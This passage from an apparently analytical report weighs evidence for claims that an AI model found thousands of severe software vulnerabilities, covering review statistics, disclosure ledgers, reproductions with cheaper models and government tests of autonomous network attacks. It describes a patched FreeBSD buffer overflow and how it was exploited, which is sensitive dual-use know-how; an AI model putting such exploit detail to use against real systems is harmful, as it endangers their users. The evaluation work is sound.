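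The 98% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels. If the model rates a flaw as high and the reviewer rates it as medium, the ratings are within one level of each other, but by the reviewer's rating the flaw is not severe. A model could rate every medium flaw as high and still score 100% on this measure.

Neither figure is a false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues did not say how many reports the reviewers rejected as not real, or whether the 198 included any of them.

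### The larger check in May

On 22 May Anthropic published the results of a much bigger review. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

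Reviewers agreed with the model's ratings less often than they had in April. If they had agreed exactly with 89% of its high and critical ratings, at least 89% of the flaws would have stayed in those two levels. Sampling error could explain a gap of a few points, but not one of almost 27. The first 198 reports were probably unusually clear cases. In the larger group, nearly a third of the confirmed flaws were less severe than the model had rated them.

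Even so, 62.4% of 6,202 is almost 3,900, which is Anthropic's estimate. This is another extrapolation from reports that Anthropic did not choose at random, but it has much more room for error. The reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 severe flaws, so only about 20% of the other 4,450 would have to be severe for the total to reach 2,000.

The May figures do not prove that Anthropic had thousands of severe flaws on 7 April, because the model had kept scanning in the meantime. The April claim also covered closed-source commercial software, which the May review left out. Anthropic was probably right about the rough number, but it had weaker evidence than the 89% figure suggested.

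In May, Anthropic also announced a larger total of more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing. It first credited these to itself and its roughly 50 partners, but later in the same post credited the partners alone. Ten thousand flaws among 50 partners would average 200 each, which fits Anthropic's statement that most partners had found hundreds. But Anthropic did not say how the partners had rated severity or how many of the reports anyone had confirmed, so this total is much harder to assess than the open-source one.

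Some coverage made the results sound firmer than they were. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026), in the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, stated that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Most of the 23,000 were candidates that no person had checked, and the model had rated nearly three quarters of them medium or low severity. The headline also called the severe flaws "critical", although Anthropic's estimate included both high and critical flaws.

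### What could outsiders check?

In April, outsiders could examine fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic had not yet published the larger review. Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) cited Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had posted a list of open questions on X. She said that Anthropic had left out the false positive rate, any comparison with existing security tools, and how much manual review the results had needed. She also said that experts could not validate Anthropic's claims because it had not released the model even to a limited group for independent evaluation. Mashable repeatedly asked Anthropic about this and got no answer.

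Khlaaf was mostly right about false positives. Carlini and colleagues had reported none so far in FFmpeg, and wrote that all 112 bugs they had sent to Firefox were real. But an older model, Opus 4.6, had found the Firefox bugs, and an automatic tool could confirm the memory errors in both projects. Carlini and colleagues gave no false-positive rate for the thousands of other findings. The May review implies that about 9% of the reports rated severe were false, which is fairly low, but that figure excludes any reports the model's own final check had already discarded.

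She was also right about the other two omissions. Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, but had not compared it at equal cost with the tools that security teams already use. It said that people checked every report before it went to a maintainer, but did not say how many hours this took.

Her point about independent evaluation needs qualifying, because the UK's AI Security Institute did get access to the model and published its results within a week of the announcement. But the institute tested whether the model could carry out attacks, so its results could not confirm a count of flaws in real software. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, which had only Anthropic's published material to go on, said the model was unavailable for independent testing but still thought that the abilities Anthropic described "appear to represent a significant change".

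Beaumont suggested instead checking whether any of the open-source flaws turned out to be important. If any did, he expected national cyber agencies to publish advisories and CISA, the US government's cyber agency, to tell organisations to patch. In April he saw almost no such advisories or instructions.

The lack of agency advisories was weak evidence so early on, because agencies mostly issue them to get people to install a fix, and almost none of these flaws had one yet. They would have been quiet whether the flaws were severe or trivial. Some agencies did publish general guidance. For example, *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, offered high-level advice to senior leaders and network defenders.

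Counting CVEs had the same limitation. On 15 April the security company VulnCheck published a search of the whole CVE catalogue. The company found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, but it could explicitly tie only one entry, the FreeBSD flaw, to Project Glasswing. More than half of the 40 were Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found before the project began.

Beaumont's test became fairer as more of the flaws became public, and some of them were clearly important. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use. It let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look legitimate. VulnCheck lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) also lists as critical a flaw in OpenSSL, another cryptography library, and one in the chat program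 Rocket.Chat that let people bypass the login and get administrator rights. The suspicion that all the flaws were trivial was therefore wrong, but these examples are weak evidence about the total.

### What the hashes could prove

To address the secrecy problem, Anthropic published hashes of 15 files in its April post. Changing a single comma in a file would produce a completely different hash.

Publishing the hashes did not help attackers, because nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash. Nobody can feasibly write a second file with the same hash either, so if another researcher had published a flaw in June, Anthropic could not have written a report about it afterwards and passed it off as one of its files from April.

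A match therefore proves when a file existed, but someone still has to read the file and test the flaw it describes to know whether that flaw is real or severe. Fifteen files also could not establish a total in the thousands. They seem to cover only about 12 discoveries, because several files appear to be pairs, with a report and a demonstration exploit for the same discovery. A hash of a full list of findings would have been more useful, because Anthropic could have revealed the list later to show how many findings it had in April.

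Anthropic's 135-day limit for releasing the files expired by 20 August for flaws reported on or before the day of the announcement. All 15 files were still secret in mid-July, and it is unclear whether Anthropic released any of them by the deadline.

Some of the flaws behind the hashes have probably become public. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a flaw that let a customer's virtual machine write to the host's memory. They didn't name the affected program, which runs virtual machines and is written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. Anthropic's dashboard now lists a flaw of this kind in Firecracker, which also fits that description. It also lists two Linux flaws and one FreeBSD flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, which matches the number of such discoveries among the 15 files. These matches are only inferences from the descriptions.

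Readers cannot use the dashboard to confirm them, because it uses a different type of hash. Anthropic introduced the dashboard on 22 May, together with a ledger that lists a separate hash for every finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hashed document includes the severity ratings known at the time, so Anthropic cannot quietly lower the model's rating after a maintainer disagrees with it.

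The dates in the ledger are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A skeptic should therefore rely only on the date the hash became public.

### Tom's Hardware and the fuzzing test

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* put the 198 reviews in its headline. It correctly said that Anthropic had extrapolated from them and could not confirm the rest, and it accurately quoted Anthropic's admission that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical. But it misread some of the other evidence.

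Anthropic tested over 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects. The article mistakenly called these entry points "open source software stacks" and said that Anthropic had found ways to crash about 600 of them. Several entry points can lead to the same faulty code, so the 595 lesser crashes may come from fewer than 595 flaws.

Tom's Hardware then pointed out that 600 crashes and ten severe vulnerabilities were "not exactly thousands of devastating exploits". However, Anthropic had based its claim of thousands on a separate search for zero-days, which could involve hundreds or thousands of runs on a single project.

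In the test, the models differed more in the severity of their crashes than in the number. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest of the five steps and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two steps, a little over twice as many as either, and was the only model to take complete control of any program.

The test also partly addresses Khlaaf's question about existing tools. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes important open-source software. The ten programs that Mythos Preview took over were fully patched, so the flaws it exploited had apparently remained despite the fuzzing. But Anthropic did not report what a fuzzer could have found for the same money.

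The article said that Mythos Preview had found several potential Linux exploits but could not use any of them because of Linux's defences. That is true of attacks over a network, but the model had succeeded at local privilege escalation nearly a dozen times. The article also called it confusing that Anthropic had counted recently patched flaws, but a flaw still counts as a discovery after it is patched.

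Tom's Hardware wrote in a subheading that many of the thousands of flaws were in older software or impossible to exploit. The examples Anthropic described were old mistakes in software that people still use. Anthropic had not said what share of the thousands an attacker could exploit, so Tom's Hardware had no more basis for writing "many" than Anthropic's readers had for assuming that most were dangerous.

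### What happened to the flaws

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's disclosures more closely than most critics. On 9 June, he complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch. It listed only 27 fixed flaws and omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the one CVE named in the April announcement. Ten findings were already past Anthropic's 90-day limit for publishing details. He also noted that Anthropic promised in one part of its policy to share details as soon as a patch came out and in another to wait about 45 days. Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw.

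After Anthropic updated the ledger in late August, Garrity (2026) counted again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The ledger included 2,736 of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic said it had made. Anthropic had marked 202 of those 2,736 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn, and 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not yet fixed. The fixed flaws were less than 1% of the 26,153 findings.

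More findings had been withdrawn than fixed, which Garrity thought cast doubt on Anthropic's claim, at the time, that 91.4% of the reviewed findings were real. This is only partly convincing, because a withdrawn finding is not necessarily a false positive. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it turns out to duplicate a known issue, or when someone edits the details and the finding gets a new hash. The low number of fixes is also poor evidence that the flaws were not real, since checking and repairing them takes a long time.

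But "real" is a broad category here. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the flaw, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Garrity found 18 published cases in which the project had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own contractors also lowered many of the ratings in the May review. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they may judge the harm better, but they might also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

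The comparison covers only flaws that maintainers chose to rate, which are not a random sample either. If one nevertheless assumes that maintainers would consider only half of the 6,202 flaws from May severe, about 3,100 remain, which is still in the thousands. But the model's own severity ratings are clearly too unreliable for counting severe flaws.

The number of reports has grown quickly. The dashboard's first totals, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied to a security mailing list in May, were 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects. The latest, from 2 November, are 5,087 vulnerabilities and 680 projects:

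| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

These totals include flaws of every severity and flaws found by other Claude models, including later Mythos models, so they can't show how many severe flaws Mythos Preview found. The May figures remain the better test of the "thousands" claim. Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but more than 60% of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through that review. Anthropic warns that those reports may contain false positives.

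The totals have also included duplicates. Anthropic reported a lower total of findings sent to maintainers in November than in October because it had removed many that described the same bugs as its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. Any count of candidates is even less certain, since nobody has checked most of them.

Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than its true positive rate, though a slow one. By that measure, maintainers had confirmed hundreds of flaws by November, not thousands. The 629 patches are 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers and less than 2% of the candidates. The real number may be somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing them and Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself.

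## Could cheaper models find the same bugs?

On 8 April, the day after Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The claim held for a flaw in FreeBSD, as long as someone first showed the models the faulty function. Later tests suggest that, with a good scaffold, cheap models can also find that flaw in a larger body of code, though they raise many false alarms. None of the tests showed a small model writing a working exploit for it.

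### The FreeBSD bug

The 17-year-old flaw is in FreeBSD's NFS server, which lets computers share files over a network. When the server checks who sent a request, it copies part of the request into a 128-byte space in memory. A header takes up the first 32 bytes, which leaves room for 96. The only length check is in another part of the code, and it allows up to 400 bytes. An attacker who sends 400 bytes therefore overwrites the next 304 bytes of memory.

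Programmers call this a buffer overflow. It is dangerous here because the computer stores a return address just beyond that space. The computer uses this address to find where to continue when the function ends, so an attacker who changes it can decide what the computer does next.

Carlini and colleagues explain that this function lacked two common defences that would normally hinder an attack. The first is a stack canary, a secret value placed in front of the return address to detect tampering. FreeBSD's settings added canaries only to functions with arrays of characters, and this one used an array of integers. The second is loading the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, which FreeBSD doesn't do.

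The bug became the standard test case mostly because it was convenient. FreeBSD had published a fix on 26 March, so anyone could get the faulty and repaired code. Anthropic had described the bug in detail, it gave an attacker full control, and the mistake fits in one short function. FreeBSD credited the discovery to "Claude" without naming a model, but Nicholas Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*.

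The FreeBSD bug is also one of the easier bugs in Anthropic's evidence. Carlini and colleagues called it "relatively straightforward" to explain, but called the OpenBSD crash "quite subtle". A test that uses only this bug therefore makes weak models look better than they are.

### Eight models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, described giving the faulty function to eight models. He told them that the function handled login data from the network and that the sender controlled the data's length. Each model got a single question and had no tools.

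All eight models spotted the overflow. The smallest was GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The code writes eight header fields of four bytes each, which leaves room for 96 bytes, as seven of the models calculated. Fort thought the eighth, DeepSeek R1, was arguably the most precise because it calculated 88.

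The models did much worse on the OpenBSD bug. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, fully explained it, though Kimi K2 explained most of it. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, but it called the OpenBSD code "robust".

The models also had a strong hint. A former penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, quotes the OpenBSD prompt, which told them to consider how two comparisons behave with "sequence number wraparound", the least obvious part of the bug. Seven of the eight models still failed to explain the whole bug.

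Fort argued that cybersecurity ability is "jagged", meaning a model can do well on one task and badly on the next, whatever its size or price. He also showed more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while GPT-OSS-120b and many larger models got it wrong. This test was somewhat dated, since Fort first ran it in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 now passes. Some of the jaggedness may also be luck, because he asked most models about each bug only once.

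### The repaired function

A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran both versions through his models three times each. The models found the flaw in the faulty code every time, but six of them also reported a flaw in the repaired code, in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The models mostly reported that a negative length could pass the new check, but the length can't be negative because FreeBSD stores it as a type of number that doesn't allow negative values.

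In Fort's runs, these six models flagged 100% of the flawed functions (sensitivity) and correctly passed 33% of the sound ones (specificity). A program that called every function vulnerable would also have a sensitivity of 100%, so that figure means little without the specificity.

Specificity matters so much because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which five are flawed, and a model flags all five. The number of false alarms then depends on how it handles the other 9,995:

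| Specificity | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | about 6,660 | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | about 100 | 5% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 33% |

At 33% specificity, checking every report for half an hour would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. The reports would include all five real flaws, but few maintainers would have the patience to find them. A model with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity would miss only two of the five flaws and raise over 6,500 fewer false alarms.

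The 33% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code. It comes from one function that looks almost exactly like a vulnerable one, and the prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which tried Mythos Preview, noticed the same bias in models generally: "Ask a model to find bugs, and it will find them".

Fort did not run Mythos Preview on the repaired function, so his test can't show that it would have done better. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that the rate of false alarms in Mythos Preview's unfiltered output is unknown. But Anthropic's scaffold let the model run the program to check whether suspected bugs were real, which Fort's models could not do. Fort similarly thought that a good system around the model had to catch false alarms.

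### From one function to a whole file

Anthropic had given each copy of Mythos Preview a file to concentrate on rather than one function. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried to reproduce this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each bug, asked them to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times per file. Three were flagship models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep described the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as open-source.

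Semgrep concluded that no model found either bug without "extremely revealing hints", but its detailed results for FreeBSD are less clear-cut. GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 got to it in seven of eight, but only after reporting something else.

The scoring was also strict. For full marks, a model had to identify the faulty function and either the 400-byte limit or the 304-byte overflow. No run did this, even when Semgrep showed the models only that function, although all three flagship models then identified the nature of the bug in every run. The limit is in another part of the code, so a model could correctly identify the bug without mentioning the limit.

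Semgrep also said that AISLE's models had received a precise description of how the vulnerability works. That criticism is unfair for the FreeBSD bug. The flagship models Semgrep tested recognised it in all 24 runs when given the isolated function and a plain prompt, so AISLE had helped its models mainly by isolating the function.

For OpenBSD, though, Fort's hint seems to have mattered a lot. None of Semgrep's runs on the whole file fully explained the bug, and Opus missed it all eight times. When given only the function, every model except Gemini usually noticed the missing check and the null pointer. But the models noticed the wraparound, which Fort's prompt had told his models to consider, in only four of 40 runs, and in one of those the model still concluded that the code was safe.

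A model that fails eight times may still be able to find the bug. If it succeeded 30% of the time, it would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Semgrep also did not test Mythos Preview, which might have missed the OpenBSD crash in eight runs too, since Anthropic had found it in a search of a thousand runs.

Another security company, Vidoc Security, got a very different result with Opus 4.6. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could look at other files. Opus found the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both found the FreeBSD bug every time, but neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg or wolfSSL flaw.

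This is good evidence that the scaffold can matter as much as the model, and that Mythos Preview was not the only model able to find the OpenBSD bug. But Vidoc Security had picked the right files in advance, and it did not say how many false alarms came from the other chunks. The FreeBSD file alone had 41 other chunks. The models were not especially cheap either, since scanning one file cost up to $30, while Anthropic's successful run on OpenBSD cost under $50.

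### Scanning everything cheaply

Fort next tested his argument more directly in *System Over Model*, which presented a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model first writes a briefing that notes, for example, where outside data enters the file and which buffers have a fixed size. It then uses the briefing to look for bugs. Finally, it reviews each finding several times and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner never runs the code, and by default it uses GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time.

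On the file with the FreeBSD bug, GPT-5.4 nano found the flaw in two of three runs. Across six models, the scanner found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. Some of the models differed from those in Fort's first test, but the pattern suggests that the extra reviews removed many false alarms and also caused some missed detections. However, Fort counted only false reports of this bug, not anything else the scanner flagged in the file.

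Fort reasoned that the scanner would also have found the bug in a search of the whole kernel, because it treats each file separately. That holds for the scan itself, but someone still has to notice the report. When he scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings survived the reviews. With help from coding assistants, he closely examined only the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest. He did not say whether the old bug would have ranked that high.

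The kernel scan did find new bugs. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, about 26 years old, whose severity was still undecided. Fort's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100 in total. These results are the best evidence that cheap models can find real flaws in a large system. Fort also reported possible bugs in OpenBSD, but did not claim to have found the 27-year-old one.

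His cost comparison was less careful. He compared the price of GPT-5.4 nano with a "price tag in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's discovery of the FreeBSD bug. Anthropic had given a similar figure for its OpenBSD search, but it gave no price in its account of the FreeBSD bug.

A researcher who blogs as clearbluejar then ran Fort's scanner on two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* covered about 50 files, the part of FreeBSD that someone looking for this kind of bug might choose. At first, the scanner failed to confirm the flaw with either model. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a length check. GPT-OSS-20b reported the flaw, but only one of its three reviews rated the finding valid and the other two rated it uncertain, so the scanner dropped it.

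The misses were mostly bad luck. In repeated scans of the faulty file alone, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times. When GPT-OSS-20b reviewed its own report again, it upheld the finding in 11 of 14 tries. A single run can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is, which is also a reason to be careful with Semgrep's results.

But more runs did not eliminate false alarms. In its first run over the 50 files, Gemma had labelled 30 findings as valid. clearbluejar read all 30 and found only one real defect, unrelated to the bug they were looking for. An extra step requiring the model to show that an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar ran the FreeBSD bug through this filter separately, it passed in all five trials.

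The filter reduces the work, but it may also discard real defects. clearbluejar described the five findings that passed the filter as code that an attacker could reach but that other checks made safe. If so, the filter removed the one real defect along with the false alarms.

AISLE's commercial system has a stronger record than the small scanner. Of the eight security advisories FreeBSD published in April, Fort counted three that credited Anthropic and three for flaws that an AISLE researcher had found with the company's system (*AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*). This shows that Anthropic was not the only company finding new FreeBSD flaws with AI. It is weaker evidence about small models, since AISLE uses a range of models, and a count of advisories doesn't show how much money or expert time went into finding each flaw.

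### Many cheap runs

In *Why Mythos doesn't matter (for us)*, written for Hacktron, a company that sells automated code scanning, the well-known hacker and video maker LiveOverflow argues that a small, cheap model with a lower chance of success can be the better buy because one can run it many times. If each run independently has a chance p of finding a bug, then n runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 10% chance per run has an 88% chance of finding the bug in 20 runs.

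He tested this on two flaws that let attackers bypass the login in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls access to websites. Hacktron's software had already mapped the code and gathered background information, and each model started from that point. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Runs that found flaw A | Runs that found flaw B | Findings per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
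| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | about 260 | $79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | about 30 | $12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | about 490 | $10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | about 78 | $2.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | about 180 | $7.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | about 264 | $3.70 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite beat Opus overall at about a twentieth of the price. LiveOverflow considered this result an outlier and suspected that Hacktron, which often used the model in development, had unintentionally tuned its prompts for it. Even so, a small model with the right prompts was enough to find these two flaws.

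The case for repetition is weaker for the other models. Twenty runs of GPT-5.4 nano would cost $56, almost as much as one run of Opus, and would return roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that each has some chance of success. Haiku never found flaw A, and if that flaw is beyond its capabilities, running it a hundred times won't help.

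LiveOverflow measured only whether the models found the two flaws, not how many of their other findings were false, so some of the small models may be worse value than they look. GPT-5.4 mini cost about the same as GPT-5.4, found flaw A equally often and found flaw B slightly more often, but it produced about 16 times as many findings to check. Anyone who had to pay a person to read them might still prefer GPT-5.4.

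Hacktron did not test Mythos Preview. LiveOverflow was writing about the ordinary web applications that make up most of the market, and he accepted that browsers and operating system kernels might need a model of Mythos Preview's class. Semgrep's later *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* also suggests that the best model depends on the kind of bug. It reports that a Mythos model came 15th out of 17 at finding one class of web flaw, and that an open-weight model beat it for $4.29 a run. The Mythos model ran inside an Anthropic product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, so the comparison was not quite even.

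### From finding to exploiting

Fort also asked his models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD bug. He told them which defences were missing, and they all suggested the right general technique. He then asked how to deliver an attack of over 1,000 bytes when the overflow has room for only 304. None suggested splitting the attack across several requests, as Mythos Preview had done. Some proposed other solutions, such as a much shorter attack, but Fort did not try to build any of them.

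Fort himself thought Mythos Preview stood out by splitting the attack across requests, but he may have credited it with another model's work. He described an exploit that used 15 requests, while Carlini and colleagues described one that used six. The 15-request version matches an exploit that the security company Calif published in March in *MAD Bugs*. Calif had asked Claude to write it from FreeBSD's public advisory, and according to flyingpenguin the model was Opus 4.6. An older model that anyone could use had therefore also split the attack across requests.

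Opus had more help than Mythos Preview. Calif published all 44 prompts, in which its staff corrected the model, told it what to try next and pointed it to an earlier FreeBSD exploit. Opus worked for about four hours and produced two working exploits. Carlini and colleagues mention a demonstration of this kind and say Mythos Preview did the same job without human guidance. Calif's result shows that an expert could get a flagship public model to exploit an easy bug once somebody had found it, but it isn't evidence about small models.

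### How commentators stretched the result

Fort listed most of the important limits of his first experiment, including that he had not tested whether the models could find the bugs in a full codebase. He also wrote that he was not denying Mythos Preview's abilities. But in the same post he concluded that "discovery-grade" abilities were already widely available, which his tests on isolated functions could not show.

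Other writers claimed more than the tests showed. Newport wrote that all eight models had "discovered the same issue", but they had recognised it in a function that Fort picked out for them. He also treated the experiment as two, one by Fort and one by the AI company Hugging Face, whose chief executive had only shared it. *Against credulous AI hype* claimed that an independent analysis had found "many of the same vulnerabilities" with much smaller models, although Fort had tested only two of the vulnerabilities. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, also went beyond what the tests in its article showed.

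In May, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* said that AISLE had "reproduced Anthropic's published results" with smaller, cheaper models. By then Fort's scanner had found the FreeBSD bug in its file, so the claim was partly true for that one discovery. But Anthropic's results also included working exploits, which AISLE had not tried to reproduce. Bruce Schneier, who runs the site, reportedly advises AISLE.

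Some of AISLE's critics overstated their case too. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* said that Semgrep's models "still mostly failed" when given only the right function, but the flagship models had recognised the FreeBSD bug every time. On the forum Hacker News, johnfn compared Mythos Preview to someone who had searched a whole continent for gold, while AISLE's researchers had pointed at a single acre. The comparison is fair to Fort's first experiment, but Anthropic had also divided the search among many copies of its model.

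Nolan (2026) explained in the Fortune article *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that AISLE's researchers already knew which code contained the bugs. Spencer Whitman of the AI security company Gray Swan told her that the hard part was locating weak points among millions of lines of code and then verifying that an attacker could use them. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might achieve comparable results, but only with more technical skill, careful prompts and better tools.

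## What did people who tested the model find?

Outside testers mostly confirmed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but their results on finding vulnerabilities were more mixed. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that the model found, while the model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used file-transfer program. The main controlled tests did not include the people and tools that defend a real network.

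### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first results in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on networks. In each puzzle, the model has to find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

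Most puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

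Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with a larger token budget. The model did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

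Neither network had active defenders or the defensive software that many companies use, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test is therefore good evidence that the model could carry out a long attack, but it doesn't show whether the model could get past a competent security team, which skeptics doubted.

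AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. These networks were also undefended, and AISI was still working on simulations with active defences.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked almost as good

OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon did about as well as Mythos Preview on some of these tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on AISI's expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. AISI averaged five runs per model, and the percentages would fit 105 attempts per model, with 75 successes for GPT-5.5 and 72 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Neither gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is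 large enough to show which model was better.

Some skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons why GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had looked so similar. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Project Glasswing's partners received in April. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

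Six of AISI's puzzles would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them under the same limit, and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Because both models solved nearly all of them, these puzzles can't show how far apart the models' abilities are.

In its later report, AISI said GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, up from the two it first reported. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in six, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish which is better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Mythos Preview was also the only model to complete Cooling Tower, which is some evidence that it is more capable.

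Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The 90% ranges were wide, 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer tests that were hard enough to separate the models, including ExploitBench.

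### ExploitBench

David Brumley, who helped create ExploitBench, wrote on the security company Bugcrowd's website that he had read one article calling Mythos the end of human application security and another calling it overhyped. He and Seunghyun Lee wanted to measure how far towards full control a model could get when starting from a known bug.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 patched bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. The researchers gave each model the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and its patch. The model had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. It got three runs per bug, and the researchers counted the best result.

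They graded the model's progress in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining control over memory inside V8's own sandbox, gaining control over memory outside it, and running code of its choice. The sandbox is a barrier meant to stop a bug in the engine from affecting the rest of the program.

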